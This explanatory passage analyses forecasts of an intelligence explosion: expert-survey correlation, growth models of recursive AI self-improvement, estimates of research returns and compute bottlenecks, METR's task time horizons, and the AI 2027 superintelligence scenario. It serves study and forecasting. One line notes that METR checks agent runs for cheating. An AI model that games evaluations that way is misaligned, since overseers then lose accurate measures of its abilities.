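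The warning should count for more than it does in their rating. If the errors of any two forecasters have a correlation of ρ, then averaging n of them is only as good as averaging

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. The 1,714 researchers who gave dates for high-level machine intelligence in 2023 would be worth 1,714 independent forecasters if ρ were zero. If ρ were 0.2, they would be worth five, and surveying another ten thousand would hardly help. Nobody can measure ρ for AGI until there is a real date to compare the forecasts with, but it is unlikely to be close to zero among people who read the same papers and use the same AI systems.

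The 13-year shift was also probably in large part a reaction to ChatGPT and GPT-4, which OpenAI released between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Anyone who has already revised their forecast because of those systems would count the same evidence twice if they revised it again in full because experts did. The shift gives them new evidence only to the extent that experts understood something about the systems that other people missed. If that makes the shift 1.2 times as likely when a takeoff is near as when it isn't, it raises a 10% probability of a near takeoff to about 12%.

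The surveys also question different people each time. LEAP can question the same people again, and 264 of its experts and superforecasters rated AI's likely impact by 2040 in both 2025 and 2026, on a ten-point scale where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months. About three quarters of the participants stayed within a point of their earlier answer, while 15% raised it by more than a point and 11% lowered it by more than a point. These forecasters changed their minds much less than the move from 2060 to 2047 might suggest, though over a shorter period and on a different question.

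Forecast dates for AGI also move later without any news. If the chance of AGI arriving is the same every year, the expected date stays equally far ahead and so moves one year later each year, just as the expected wait for a 1 on a twenty-sided die is still twenty rolls after any number of misses. Between early 2025 and early 2026, the Metaculus median moved two years later. About half of that shift could be due to the passage of time, so it would be a mistake to read all of it as growing doubt.

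Forecasts can also affect what they predict. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's law, which chip companies adopted as a target and then worked to meet. Early dates for AGI attract money and talent in the same way, so an earlier median forecast might bring AGI closer even if the forecasters had no special insight.

### What would change forecasters' minds

Surveys can also ask people how they would respond to a particular sign, which is more informative about warning signs than asking for a date. METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot with the Forecasting Research Institute in which 8 experts and 10 superforecasters estimated the chance that AI progress would triple in speed before 2029. At that speed, two years would bring as much progress as the six years from 2018 to 2024. The pilot measured progress in "effective compute", which counts both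 extra computing power and better algorithms. The median estimate was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters.

They then supposed that AI systems had outperformed human researchers on open-ended research projects lasting a month. The superforecasters' median rose to 18%, which implies they thought this result about 2.5 times as likely if the acceleration was coming as if it wasn't. The experts' median hardly moved, to 20.5%. AI beating people at day-long research tasks would have changed neither group's forecasts much, because many already expected that by 2027. Some experts would raise their forecasts more, to above 50%, if a panel of their colleagues agreed that AI could replace human researchers.

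The groups still disagreed widely about what would follow. Experts gave a median chance of over 18% to each of four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving in a year, while superforecasters gave each less than 0.5%. The gap remained even when the forecasts assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration. As METR says, these figures are fragile because there were so few participants, and some participants disagreed by factors of hundreds or more. But the figures suggest that if AI did a month-long research project well, the two groups would come closer to agreeing on whether progress will speed up, but would remain almost as divided about whether a speedup would transform the world.

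## When self-improvement would produce a singularity

The forecasters in these surveys disagree widely about an intelligence explosion, but it isn't clear from their percentages what they disagree about. Mathematical models are more useful for identifying the disagreement because they reduce the question to a few quantities that somebody could in principle measure. In these models, whether a machine that can design better machines sets off the explosion Good predicted depends on how much each improvement speeds up the next and how quickly further improvements get harder to find.

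### The growth equation

The simplest model has a single equation. Let A be the capability of AI systems on some scale, and suppose that the speed at which A rises depends on A itself:

dA/dt = kA<sup>r</sup>

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, starts from this equation, in which k sets the overall pace and r, the feedback exponent, sets how strongly current capability speeds up further gains. If r is exactly 1, A grows exponentially and every doubling takes the same time. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and A reaches infinity in a finite time.

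Suppose A starts at 1 and k is 1 per year.

| r | A after t years | After 1 year | After 4 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | (1 + 0.2t)<sup>5</sup> | 2.49 | 19 | 32 |
| 1 | e<sup>t</sup> | 2.72 | 55 | 148 |
| 1.2 | 1/(1 − 0.2t)<sup>5</sup> | 3.05 | 3,125 | infinite |

After a year, the curve that goes to infinity is only 23% above the one that is slowing down. It passes one million within the last four months before it becomes infinite.

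The three cases would be even harder to tell apart in real data, because nobody knows k beforehand. A forecaster has to fit k to the data, and with suitable values of k all three curves start at 1 and reach 2.72 after a year. Halfway through the year they are at 1.69, 1.65 and 1.61, so the outer two are each within 3% of the exponential. Measurements of AI progress are much less precise than that. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites two estimates of how fast AI algorithms as a whole improve, 3.5-fold a year and tenfold a year.

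The time it takes to reach infinity also depends heavily on r. In the same example, it is 5 years if r is 1.2, 10 years if r is 1.1 and 50 years if r is 1.02. So even convincing evidence that r is slightly above 1 would not be a reason to expect a singularity soon. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues make the same point in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* about their model of the whole economy, in which growth just past the threshold may take many decades to become explosive.

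### Where the exponent comes from

Ord derives r from an equation for research in general that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

dA/dt = δL<sup>λ</sup>A<sup>1−β</sup>

In this equation, A is the level of technology, L is research labour and δ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, allows for duplicated effort. Twice as many researchers working at once achieve less than twice as much, partly because some pursue the same ideas. If λ is 0.5, doubling their number raises the rate of progress by 41%. The exponent β allows for ideas getting harder to find. If β is 0.5 and the number of researchers stays the same, the percentage growth rate falls by 29% each time technology doubles. A fixed number of human researchers therefore can't sustain even exponential growth.

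AI changes this if it can do the research itself. Let A now be the computational efficiency of AI, meaning how much research work it does with a given amount of computing power. The total research labour L is then the available compute, C, multiplied by A. Putting CA in place of L gives

dA/dt = δC<sup>λ</sup>A<sup>1+λ−β</sup>

With compute fixed, this becomes the earlier growth equation, with r = 1 + λ − β. Each doubling of efficiency doubles the AI workforce, which multiplies the growth rate by 2<sup>λ</sup>, but ideas also become harder to find, which divides it by 2<sup>β</sup>. So r is above 1 if λ is larger than β.

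The derivation assumes that AI does all the research, though Ord notes that more complicated models can mix human and AI labour. It also describes AI researchers growing in number but not in intelligence. Ord calls this a labour explosion and treats it as something of a lower bound, because AI could also work on making its successors more intelligent.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, uses r differently, to mean the number of times software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Cunningham and colleagues call this the return to research, which is less confusing. In Ord's notation it is λ/β, because if research effort grows at a steady rate, technology eventually grows λ/β times as fast. The return to research and Ord's r pass 1 at the same point, but their values otherwise differ. A return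 of 1.4 corresponds to an r of 1.29 if λ is 1 and 1.14 if λ is 0.5.

Forethought illustrates the threshold with an AI that writes one research paper a month. Two papers are enough to double its efficiency, so the same hardware can run two AIs. If the next doubling needs 6 papers and the one after it 18, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If the second and third doublings need only 3 and 4.5 papers, the three take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and infinitely many doublings fit into eight months if the pattern continues. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress speeds up only if each doubling needs less than twice as many papers as the last.

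Software progress can be fast even while it is slowing down. If the first doubling takes a month and the return to research is 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the one before, but software still becomes about thirty times better within a year.

### Explosive growth without an infinity

In the growth equation, anything faster than exponential reaches infinity on a finite date. Ord shows that this is a consequence of using a power of A and isn't true of fast growth in general. His main example is

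dA/dt = A log A

If A starts at 2, it reaches 6.6 after one year, 168 after two and 1.1 million after three. It eventually grows faster than any exponential but never reaches infinity, because its doubling times don't shrink quickly enough. When r is 1.2, each doubling takes 87% as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. With A log A, successive doublings take 0.69, 0.41, 0.29 and 0.22 years, roughly in proportion to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4. The sum of those fractions grows without limit as the series continues, so A stays finite at any given time.

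Growth could follow this equation if A were the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution rose with the logarithm of the number of others it could learn from. Ord considers this a narrow possibility, since slightly more duplicated effort would prevent it.

His second correction matters more. The growth equation assumes that progress is continuous, with each slightly better AI immediately starting to improve its successor. In practice, people or AI systems have to design, train and deploy a new system before it can contribute to the next one. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time.

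If dA/dt = A<sup>2</sup>, A goes from 1 to infinity in a year. Suppose instead that A increases by A<sup>2</sup> once a year, at the end of each generation. It then goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. As long as generations have some minimum length, even a second, only a finite number of them fit before any date, and each adds a finite amount, so A can't reach infinity on a finite date.

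A true mathematical singularity therefore needs generation times that shrink toward zero fast enough for their total to be finite. The gains in each generation can then be small. If generations last a year, six months, three months and so on, adding 1 to A each time is enough to reach infinity within two years. The AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff described a similar loop in 1985, in which AI researchers ran on the chips they were improving, so each doubling of chip speed halved the time to the next.

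Ord thinks generation times are highly unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. In his examples, a self-improvement loop takes decades if it involves a new way of manufacturing chips, months if it improves training methods, and seconds if it changes the software that surrounds a model and lets it use tools. The quickest loops change only a small part of what makes an AI good at research, so they would probably run out of gains if everything else stayed the same. Forethought suggests that AI could keep making training runs shorter, but they too would eventually reach a minimum length. Philip Trammell's July 2026 report for Epoch AI, which *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) cites, adds that even fully automated research could face delays because some of the work can't run in parallel.

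Growth can still be very rapid when there is a minimum generation time. Suppose each generation doubles A, the first takes a year, and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, down to a minimum of one month. After ten years, when A would have reached infinity without the minimum, it is about 8.6 billion times its starting value and growing about 4,000-fold a year. Ord thinks an intelligence explosion could plausibly go through similar phases: exponential growth at human speed, acceleration as the loop gets quicker, exponential growth at machine speed, and finally a plateau.

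That would easily be a singularity in the sense of a point where earlier forecasts stop working. Even a constant tenfold speed-up would bring a decade's progress every year.

A mathematical singularity would also be hard to recognise from data. If A grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next, 30% in the third and so on, it would stay finite forever, though many people would think it was approaching a singularity. Whether A becomes infinite in finite time depends on how it affects its own growth at every level, however high, so measurements over a limited range can't confirm or rule out a singularity without strong assumptions about the equation. Ord would still count returns above 1 over some range as limited evidence for an explosion.

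Whether progress looks like a singularity also depends on the scale used to measure it. The average time between an AI's mistakes goes to infinity when its reliability on a set of tasks reaches 100%, even though the AI has only stopped making mistakes on those tasks.

### Estimates of the return to research

Forethought estimates the return to research from the progress human researchers have made so far. If AI software has doubled more times than the total effort that went into it, the return has been above 1. Forethought assumes the return would stay the same once AI did the research.

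The main estimates come from Epoch AI, whose central estimate of the return for computer vision is 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other areas are 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for how efficiently game-playing systems learn from data, and 3.5 for programs that solve a standard kind of logic problem. Language models matter most, since automated researchers would probably be built on them. Forethought judges that language models' efficiency doubles about every six months, and reports a preliminary analysis by Epoch AI in which their return is at least as high as that of computer vision.

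Four of the five central estimates are above 1, which favours an explosion, but the evidence is weaker than this count suggests. The range for computer vision includes values well below 1. The analysis also measured effort by the number of researchers in the field, although computing power per researcher was growing too. If some of the progress came from that extra compute, the analysis wrongly attributed it to researchers and overestimated the return.

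Cunningham and colleagues count the compute used for experiments as part of research effort. They assume that algorithmic efficiency, the number of researchers and the compute for experiments all triple each year. Software then improves exactly as fast as research effort grows, so the return to research is 1, which is the threshold.

### How strong the whole loop is

A return slightly above 1 would be enough if AI did all of the research, but in 2026 people still do much of it. Cunningham and eight other economists, at METR and several universities, therefore multiply three quantities:

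- the return to research
- the increase in research effort when AI becomes more capable
- the increase in AI capability when algorithms become more efficient

If the product is above 1, progress speeds up even when the number of human researchers and the amount of compute stay the same, which the economists call self-sustaining acceleration. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one score, and find that the score rises by about 6.5 points when effective compute grows 2.7-fold. They assume the return to research is 1, so each extra point on the index has to raise research productivity by about 15% for the acceleration to sustain itself.

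The economists estimate the actual effect by comparing two of Anthropic's models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. In early 2025, studies had found no clear benefit to engineers from using AI. A year or so later, Anthropic's technical staff put their own speed-up at about fourfold. That works out to 9% a point, compounded over the 16 points, so the loop has a little more than half the strength it needs. The economists think the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

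In *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, the technology forecaster and novelist Ramez Naam (2026) thinks the loop is much weaker, and would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. His estimate uses the same economic model, so it isn't independent evidence. Lambert (2026), in *Lossy self-improvement*, reaches a similar conclusion without such a calculation. Lambert accepts that self-improvement is real but denies that it leads to a fast takeoff.

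Small changes to the assumptions can turn one estimate into the other. Cunningham and colleagues warn that speeding up people's work raises research output by a smaller factor, because that work is only part of research. They also cite an estimate that salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If only that third of the research becomes four times as productive, the gain is under 3% per point and the loop is about 5 times too weak. If it becomes only twice as productive, the top of the range in a METR survey of technical workers, the loop is about 11 times too weak.

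But the answer reverses if algorithms become ten times as efficient each year, as in one published estimate, rather than three times. The return to research then rises from 1 to 2.1, and the threshold falls to about 7% per point, below the estimated 9%. Research effort may also be growing faster than the economists assumed, which would push the threshold back up. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute spent on running coding agents grew a hundredfold in six months.

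The calculation can come out on either side of the threshold, so it can't rule much out. In a note for METR, two of the economists describe their calibration as very loose and say they can't exclude a long and rapid acceleration. The 9% is also an average over more than a year in which AI became steadily more useful. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last 8 of the 16 points, the gain would have been 19% a point, enough to pass the original threshold.

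Naam also sees no sign of runaway acceleration, and he points out that keeping up the present pace takes exponentially more resources. Better AI may be needed just to offset the growing difficulty of the research. This last argument is a good one, because if problems get harder as fast as people become more productive, progress won't speed up.

By contrast, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects AI to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030. He cites METR's finding in November that Anthropic was making progress on well-defined tasks twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly because of AI. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, notes that METR considered its estimate substantially uncertain and that Anthropic redacted the evidence METR had found most useful.

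METR's finding came out after Naam's essay and weakens his claim that nothing is speeding up, but it doesn't show that the acceleration sustains itself. AI companies were also adding compute, and a single large boost from coding agents could double the pace once without doubling it again. Later that month, Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, replied to forecasts like Patel's with data from inside OpenAI and Google showing that AI handles much shorter tasks in real research than its benchmark scores suggest.

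If the self-improvement loop is weak today, that is much stronger evidence against a takeoff in the next few years than against one by 2050. A loop five or ten times too weak to produce a takeoff would be surprising two years before one, but not twenty years before, because coding agents had no clear benefit as recently as early 2025.

### Compute and other bottlenecks

Researchers need computers to test their ideas, and better software doesn't by itself add chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to the final training of models.

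How much this limits an explosion depends on how well extra thinking can substitute for experiments. Suppose researchers' work makes up a third of the research process and experiments the other two thirds. If thinking can partly replace experiments, a thousand times as much research labour might produce ten times as much progress, and adding more would keep helping. But if each project needs a fixed number of experiments, even infinitely fast researchers would save only a third of the time, making progress 1.5 times as fast.

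Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried in 2025 to measure this substitution from changes in the relative prices of labour and compute. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, describe the findings as inconclusive. One difficulty is that nobody knows whether experiments have to get bigger as the leading models do. If small experiments are good enough, more efficient algorithms reduce the compute each one needs, so a fixed stock of chips can run more of them. Forethought relies on this to get round the compute bottleneck. Such efficiency gains help much less if ideas have to be tested at nearly full size.

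Hans Gundlach and colleagues published evidence later in 2025 that makes Forethought's workaround look less promising. They found that training algorithms improved about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold a year for small ones. Some of the apparent gains from better software therefore depended on developers using more compute. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example, in which capability is training compute T multiplied by either algorithm quality A or T, whichever is smaller. If T is 10, raising A from 2 to 10 takes capability from 20 to 100, but raising it from 10 to 1,000 adds nothing. In that case, better software could not cause an intelligence explosion without more compute. The real effect is presumably milder, but estimates of the return to research that leave it out will overstate the progress possible once compute stops growing.

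Progress could also speed up for a while and then stall because AI can improve some parts of the process but not others. Suppose training a model involves two procedures that each use half of the compute. If AI cuts the compute for one of them to almost nothing but can't improve the other, the total only halves. Some procedures also have little room for improvement. A program that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

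Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking results takes few resources, such as making existing models run faster, and less with new model designs. Patel is more optimistic because AI companies mainly want methods that work and don't need the deep new theories that mathematicians value. He thinks much of AI research consists of combining and testing known ideas, which current systems do well. Even if he is right about that, progress may be slower than he expects, because testing uses up compute.

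Compute can grow too, because AI products bring in money for more chips and AI can help design better ones. In a model by Davidson and colleagues that includes these feedback loops, automating 13% of the tasks in every part of the economy is enough for explosive growth. Automating a task in chip research does about ten times as much to produce explosive growth as automating one in the production of ordinary goods and services. But the 13% figure assumes that tasks only people can do never hold the rest back, and Davidson and colleagues consider such bottlenecks important. Each cycle of a loop that depends on new chips and factories also takes a long time, so these loops would probably add to an acceleration slowly.

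### Measurements that could settle the dispute

AI companies hold most of the missing numbers. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how quickly their algorithms are becoming more efficient, how much of their research budget goes to people, data, experiments and running AI, and what share of technical advances AI produces. They found no public data on how much companies spend on running AI for their own research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) starts to fill that gap by comparing the company's internal use of AI agents with its labour costs.

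A company could measure the compute bottleneck directly by giving its research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and comparing their progress. Since this would be expensive, the economists suggest asking research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with twice as much of both. If managers expected little gain from doubling researchers alone but much more from doubling both, compute would be a serious bottleneck, and a much larger AI workforce would help less than Forethought expects. If they expected most of the gain from doubling researchers alone, Naam's case would be weaker.

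Ord suggests that governments could require the leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for training new models. A continued fall in these times over several generations would be much stronger evidence that the loop was speeding up than a single quick release, since a company can rush one model out. The level at which the times stopped falling would help show how fast progress could eventually become.

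## The length of tasks AI can do, and the AI 2027 forecast

AI companies keep most of their generation times and research budgets private, but outsiders can test a model once it is on sale. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete at a given success rate, usually 50%. Task length is the time a skilled human needs to do the task. *AI 2027*, the best-known dated forecast of a takeoff, starts from an extrapolation of those measurements.

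### How METR measures a time horizon

METR begins with tasks that a computer can score. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) combined two existing collections, RE-Bench and HCAST, with 66 shorter tasks. Most are problems in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. By early 2026 the set contained about 230 tasks, which took people from a second to more than 20 hours.

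Skilled contractors with an average of about five years' experience then do the tasks as quickly as they can. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the length of a task is usually the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, so a task that took one person an hour and another four hours counts as a two-hour task. If METR has no reliable timings for a task, it uses experts' estimates or times from its own quality checks.

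Each AI agent tries each task six times, and METR checks the runs for cheating. It then fits a logistic curve that predicts the agent's success from the length of the task:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)<sup>s</sup>)

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50% horizon and s is the steepness of the curve. If s is 1 and h is 8 hours, the model completes 8-hour tasks half the time, 2-hour tasks 80% of the time and 32-hour tasks 20% of the time. It reaches 99% only on tasks of about five minutes or less. METR doesn't report 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short.

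The fourfold gap between the 50% and 80% horizons in this example is realistic. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) estimates the gap at about two doublings. If the horizons double every seven months, models can do tasks with 80% success about 14 months after they could do them with 50% success. The two horizons have grown at almost the same rate, with the 50% horizon doubling every 212 days and the 80% horizon every 213 days.

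A time horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long an AI can work alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, not the chance of success on each one. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

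### Seven months or four

Kwa and colleagues found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and suspected that growth had sped up in 2024. Later measurements supported them. In January 2026 METR re-estimated the horizons of 14 models with a larger set of tasks. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the new figures, calculates that horizons were growing about tenfold a year (doubling about every 3.6 months), compared with about threefold a year before 2024.

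METR published another update on 20 November 2026, with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, or 40 hours, and that horizons are still doubling about every 3.6 months. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 59 minutes in February 2025. At the slower rate of one doubling every seven months, the best models would have reached only about 8 hours by November 2026.

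The horizon of any one model is much less certain than the trend. METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In March, METR (2026) described errors of a factor of two in each direction as common, so a model with an estimated horizon of 40 hours could have a true horizon anywhere between 20 and 80 hours.

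*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a study of the software business, counts 167 hours as a work month and 2,000 as a work year. The table starts from a 50% horizon of 40 hours in November 2026, with the 80% horizon set at a quarter of that length.

| Horizon | Doubling every seven months | Doubling every four months |
|---|---|---|
| One work month at 50% | early 2028 | July 2027 |
| One work year at 50% | early 2030 | October 2028 |
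| One work year at 80% | May 2031 | June 2029 |

If the true starting point is 20 hours, every date moves back by one doubling, which is seven months at most. The doubling time matters more, as the growth rate did in Kurzweil's forecast. But even in the slow column, task length reaches a work year almost twenty years before 2050. Anyone who accepts these measurements and still expects no takeoff by then must think either that the trend won't continue or that AI with a long horizon on METR's tasks still won't be able to take over AI research.

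Ajeya Cotra, a researcher now at METR, based a forecast on the long-run trend and soon found it too low. On 14 January 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours, she forecast 24 hours by the end of the year. The long-run trend implied a little under 20, and she went higher in case growth had sped up. Seven weeks later, after Opus 4.6's horizon was estimated at 12 hours, she judged her forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), though she did not take the estimate literally, given its error bars. Her original range deserves some credit for including a 20% chance of a horizon above 40 hours, about where the best models were in November.

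### What the horizon leaves out

METR has always had too few long tasks. In March 2026 none took more than 30 hours, and METR warns on its website that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The shortage was also a problem at shorter lengths. *How to game the METR plot* criticizes people for drawing conclusions about AGI from just 14 tasks. Its example is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which succeeded on about 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours but none lasting two to four. Those failures pulled the fitted curve down, so the model's estimated horizon was 59 minutes.

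The measured horizons also depend on the type of curve fitted to the data. Failures on easy tasks make a logistic curve much flatter. METR estimates that other reasonable curves would lower recent 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise 80% horizons by up to 100%.

The human timings are another source of error. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that accounting for failed human attempts raises horizons by 28 to 47%, and that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3. Yet the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount doesn't affect how fast horizons grow. The doubling time could still be biased if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best engineers. Long tasks would then look shorter than they are for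 an ordinary expert, and horizons would have grown faster than the published trend.

It is also unclear whether each doubling is an equal step. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) finds that the logarithm of the time a task takes humans predicts fairly well overall how hard it is for AI, but the relationship has a kink between 2 and 30 minutes. Time horizons can grow unusually fast or slowly across such a range even if AI's underlying pace of improvement stays the same.

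METR's tasks bear little resemblance to most work, which matters more for a takeoff. They are self-contained and have clear instructions, and a program scores the result. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result rather than only whether it passed the automatic tests. The human times come from people new to the project, who are slower than employees who know the code. High scores on such tasks therefore don't guarantee gains at work, and in METR's 2025 trial of developer productivity, experienced programmers took longer when they used AI tools.

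Transformer's *Against the METR graph* says that people often share the graph to suggest that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. METR says that an 8-hour horizon doesn't imply such replacement, and that horizons differ enormously between kinds of work. In January 2026, METR noted that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require using a computer by sight, and put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee at about two minutes.

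Even within software, a model's time horizon depends on the tasks and the required success rate. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicted 50% horizons of "years to decades" by the end of 2026 for software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. At 90% reliability, its prediction was hours or days.

METR's November update included tasks that need judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers to score, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing good tests is a normal part of AI research, so the models' failure at it is more relevant to a takeoff than another doubling in the length of well-defined programming tasks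 they can do.

Naam's data from inside OpenAI and Google support the same conclusion. At 80% success, the horizons implied by the models' benchmark scores were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's. He derived the implied horizons from general test scores, so METR might have measured different ones. If AI were improving as fast at real work as on benchmarks, closing a 33-fold gap would take about five doublings, or 20 months at the fast rate and three years at the slow one. That would be a short delay for anyone interested in 2050. But Naam reports that AI is improving more slowly at real work, and that the gap at OpenAI widened between June and October.

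The measure starts to lose its meaning once horizons reach weeks. METR counts only work that people can't easily split into independent pieces, so a thousand one-hour problems don't make a thousand-hour task. Few projects that take months fit this description, since people usually divide them up and change the goals along the way. Paying several engineers to spend months on the same problem would also be very expensive, so the completion times for humans become guesses. METR admits the difficulty in a November post by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

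### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) estimates how capable each model is and how hard each test is, without relying on how long tasks take humans. This lets it compare models that never took the same test. Old tests that every model now passes can still link early models to recent ones. Cunningham and colleagues used the ECI to estimate the strength of the self-improvement loop.

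Epoch AI checked four measures, including the ECI, and found a clear acceleration starting around the time of the first reasoning models in 2024. Developers train these models to work through a problem before answering, mostly on problems whose answers a computer can check. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much in abilities that are harder to check. The ECI supports the change in METR's trend, but the two aren't really independent because both depend heavily on programming and similar tasks.

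METR reported in November that Anthropic's pace of progress had nearly doubled, which may be a second acceleration. According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), METR measured a 1.9-fold speed-up since October 2025 on Anthropic's own version of the index. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) that the rate rose from about 15 points a year to about 29, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 for the speed-up. When METR changed its assumptions about how hard the tests were, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which is almost no speed-up, to 2.9, which is nearly a tripling.

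An intelligence explosion would need such increases to continue, and these results show at most two. A higher score also doesn't guarantee that a model will do better work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard for an employee, including the two at the top of the index.

### From time horizons to superintelligence

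The AI Futures Project, led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027* in April 2025. *AI 2027* follows an imaginary company, OpenBrain, month by month. OpenBrain has a superhuman coder in March 2027 and superintelligence by around the end of that year.

AI 2027 first extends METR's 80% horizon until AI can do software projects that take people years. It predicts that AI will replace human programmers at about that point. In later versions the team calls this milestone the Automated Coder, reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software. The company then runs a huge number of copies of the coder, which speeds up its research and leads to a Superhuman AI Researcher, reached when the company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. Those systems design better successors, and so on up to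 superintelligence.

METR's data are relevant only to the first part of the forecast. Everything after the coder depends on the strength of the self-improvement loop, which Naam thinks is several times too weak. The first version of the team's model also left out the time needed to retrain an AI with each new algorithm. When the team added this in August 2026, very fast takeoffs became less likely in the model, as expected from Ord's argument about generation times.

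Even the first part depends on *AI 2027*'s assumption that the doubling time will itself shrink, which METR's trend does not establish. One reason to expect this is that moving from one-year to two-year projects probably requires few new skills, whereas moving from one-hour to two-hour tasks may require several. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* gives another reason by comparing models with METR's human testers, who also fail at long tasks. If a model did as well as people at every task length, its horizon measured against theirs would be infinite, because there would be no length at which people overtook it. Its abilities would still be limited.

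The effect on dates is large. Suppose the 80% horizon is 3.1 hours in April 2026, as METR measured for a preview of Claude Mythos, and the next doubling takes four months.

| 80% horizon | Every doubling takes four months | Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last |
|---|---|---|
| One work year | May 2029 | May 2028 |
| Three work years | December 2029 | July 2028 |
| Infinite | never | August 2029 |

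If the doubling time is constant, requiring an automated coder to handle tasks of three work years instead of one delays the forecast date by seven months. If each doubling is shorter than the last, the delay is only about two months, and any requirement, even a million work years, is met before September 2029. The date therefore depends much more on the assumption about doubling times than on the data. METR found that an ordinary exponential fitted its measurements up to March 2025 much better than a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date, although, as the growth equation showed, the two kinds of curve can look alike until quite late.

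An early check went against *AI 2027*. The LessWrong user tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, reported in August that GPT-5 had an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. A commenter replied that the accelerating curve in *AI 2027* projected four hours by the end of the year, which now looked out of reach. The commenter was right, as the Mythos preview still fell short of four hours the following spring. By then, progress was more than three months behind the curve.

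FutureSearch, a forecasting company that adapted the AI 2027 team's models in 2025, expected superhuman coders later than the team did because of research bottlenecks, the companies' commercial incentives and government intervention. A year later, it found many of the scenario's specific predictions "scarily close" to reality.

### How the dates and grades have moved

Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland moved their dates later during 2025, towards FutureSearch's, and then moved them earlier again. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, which they published with Halstead in April 2026, reported that Kokotajlo's median date for an Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. He had shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 because of new measurements. He had also cut the 80% horizon that he thought a coder would need from three years to one,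 because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. This second change was a judgement about what the measurements meant and wasn't required by any new point on METR's graph.

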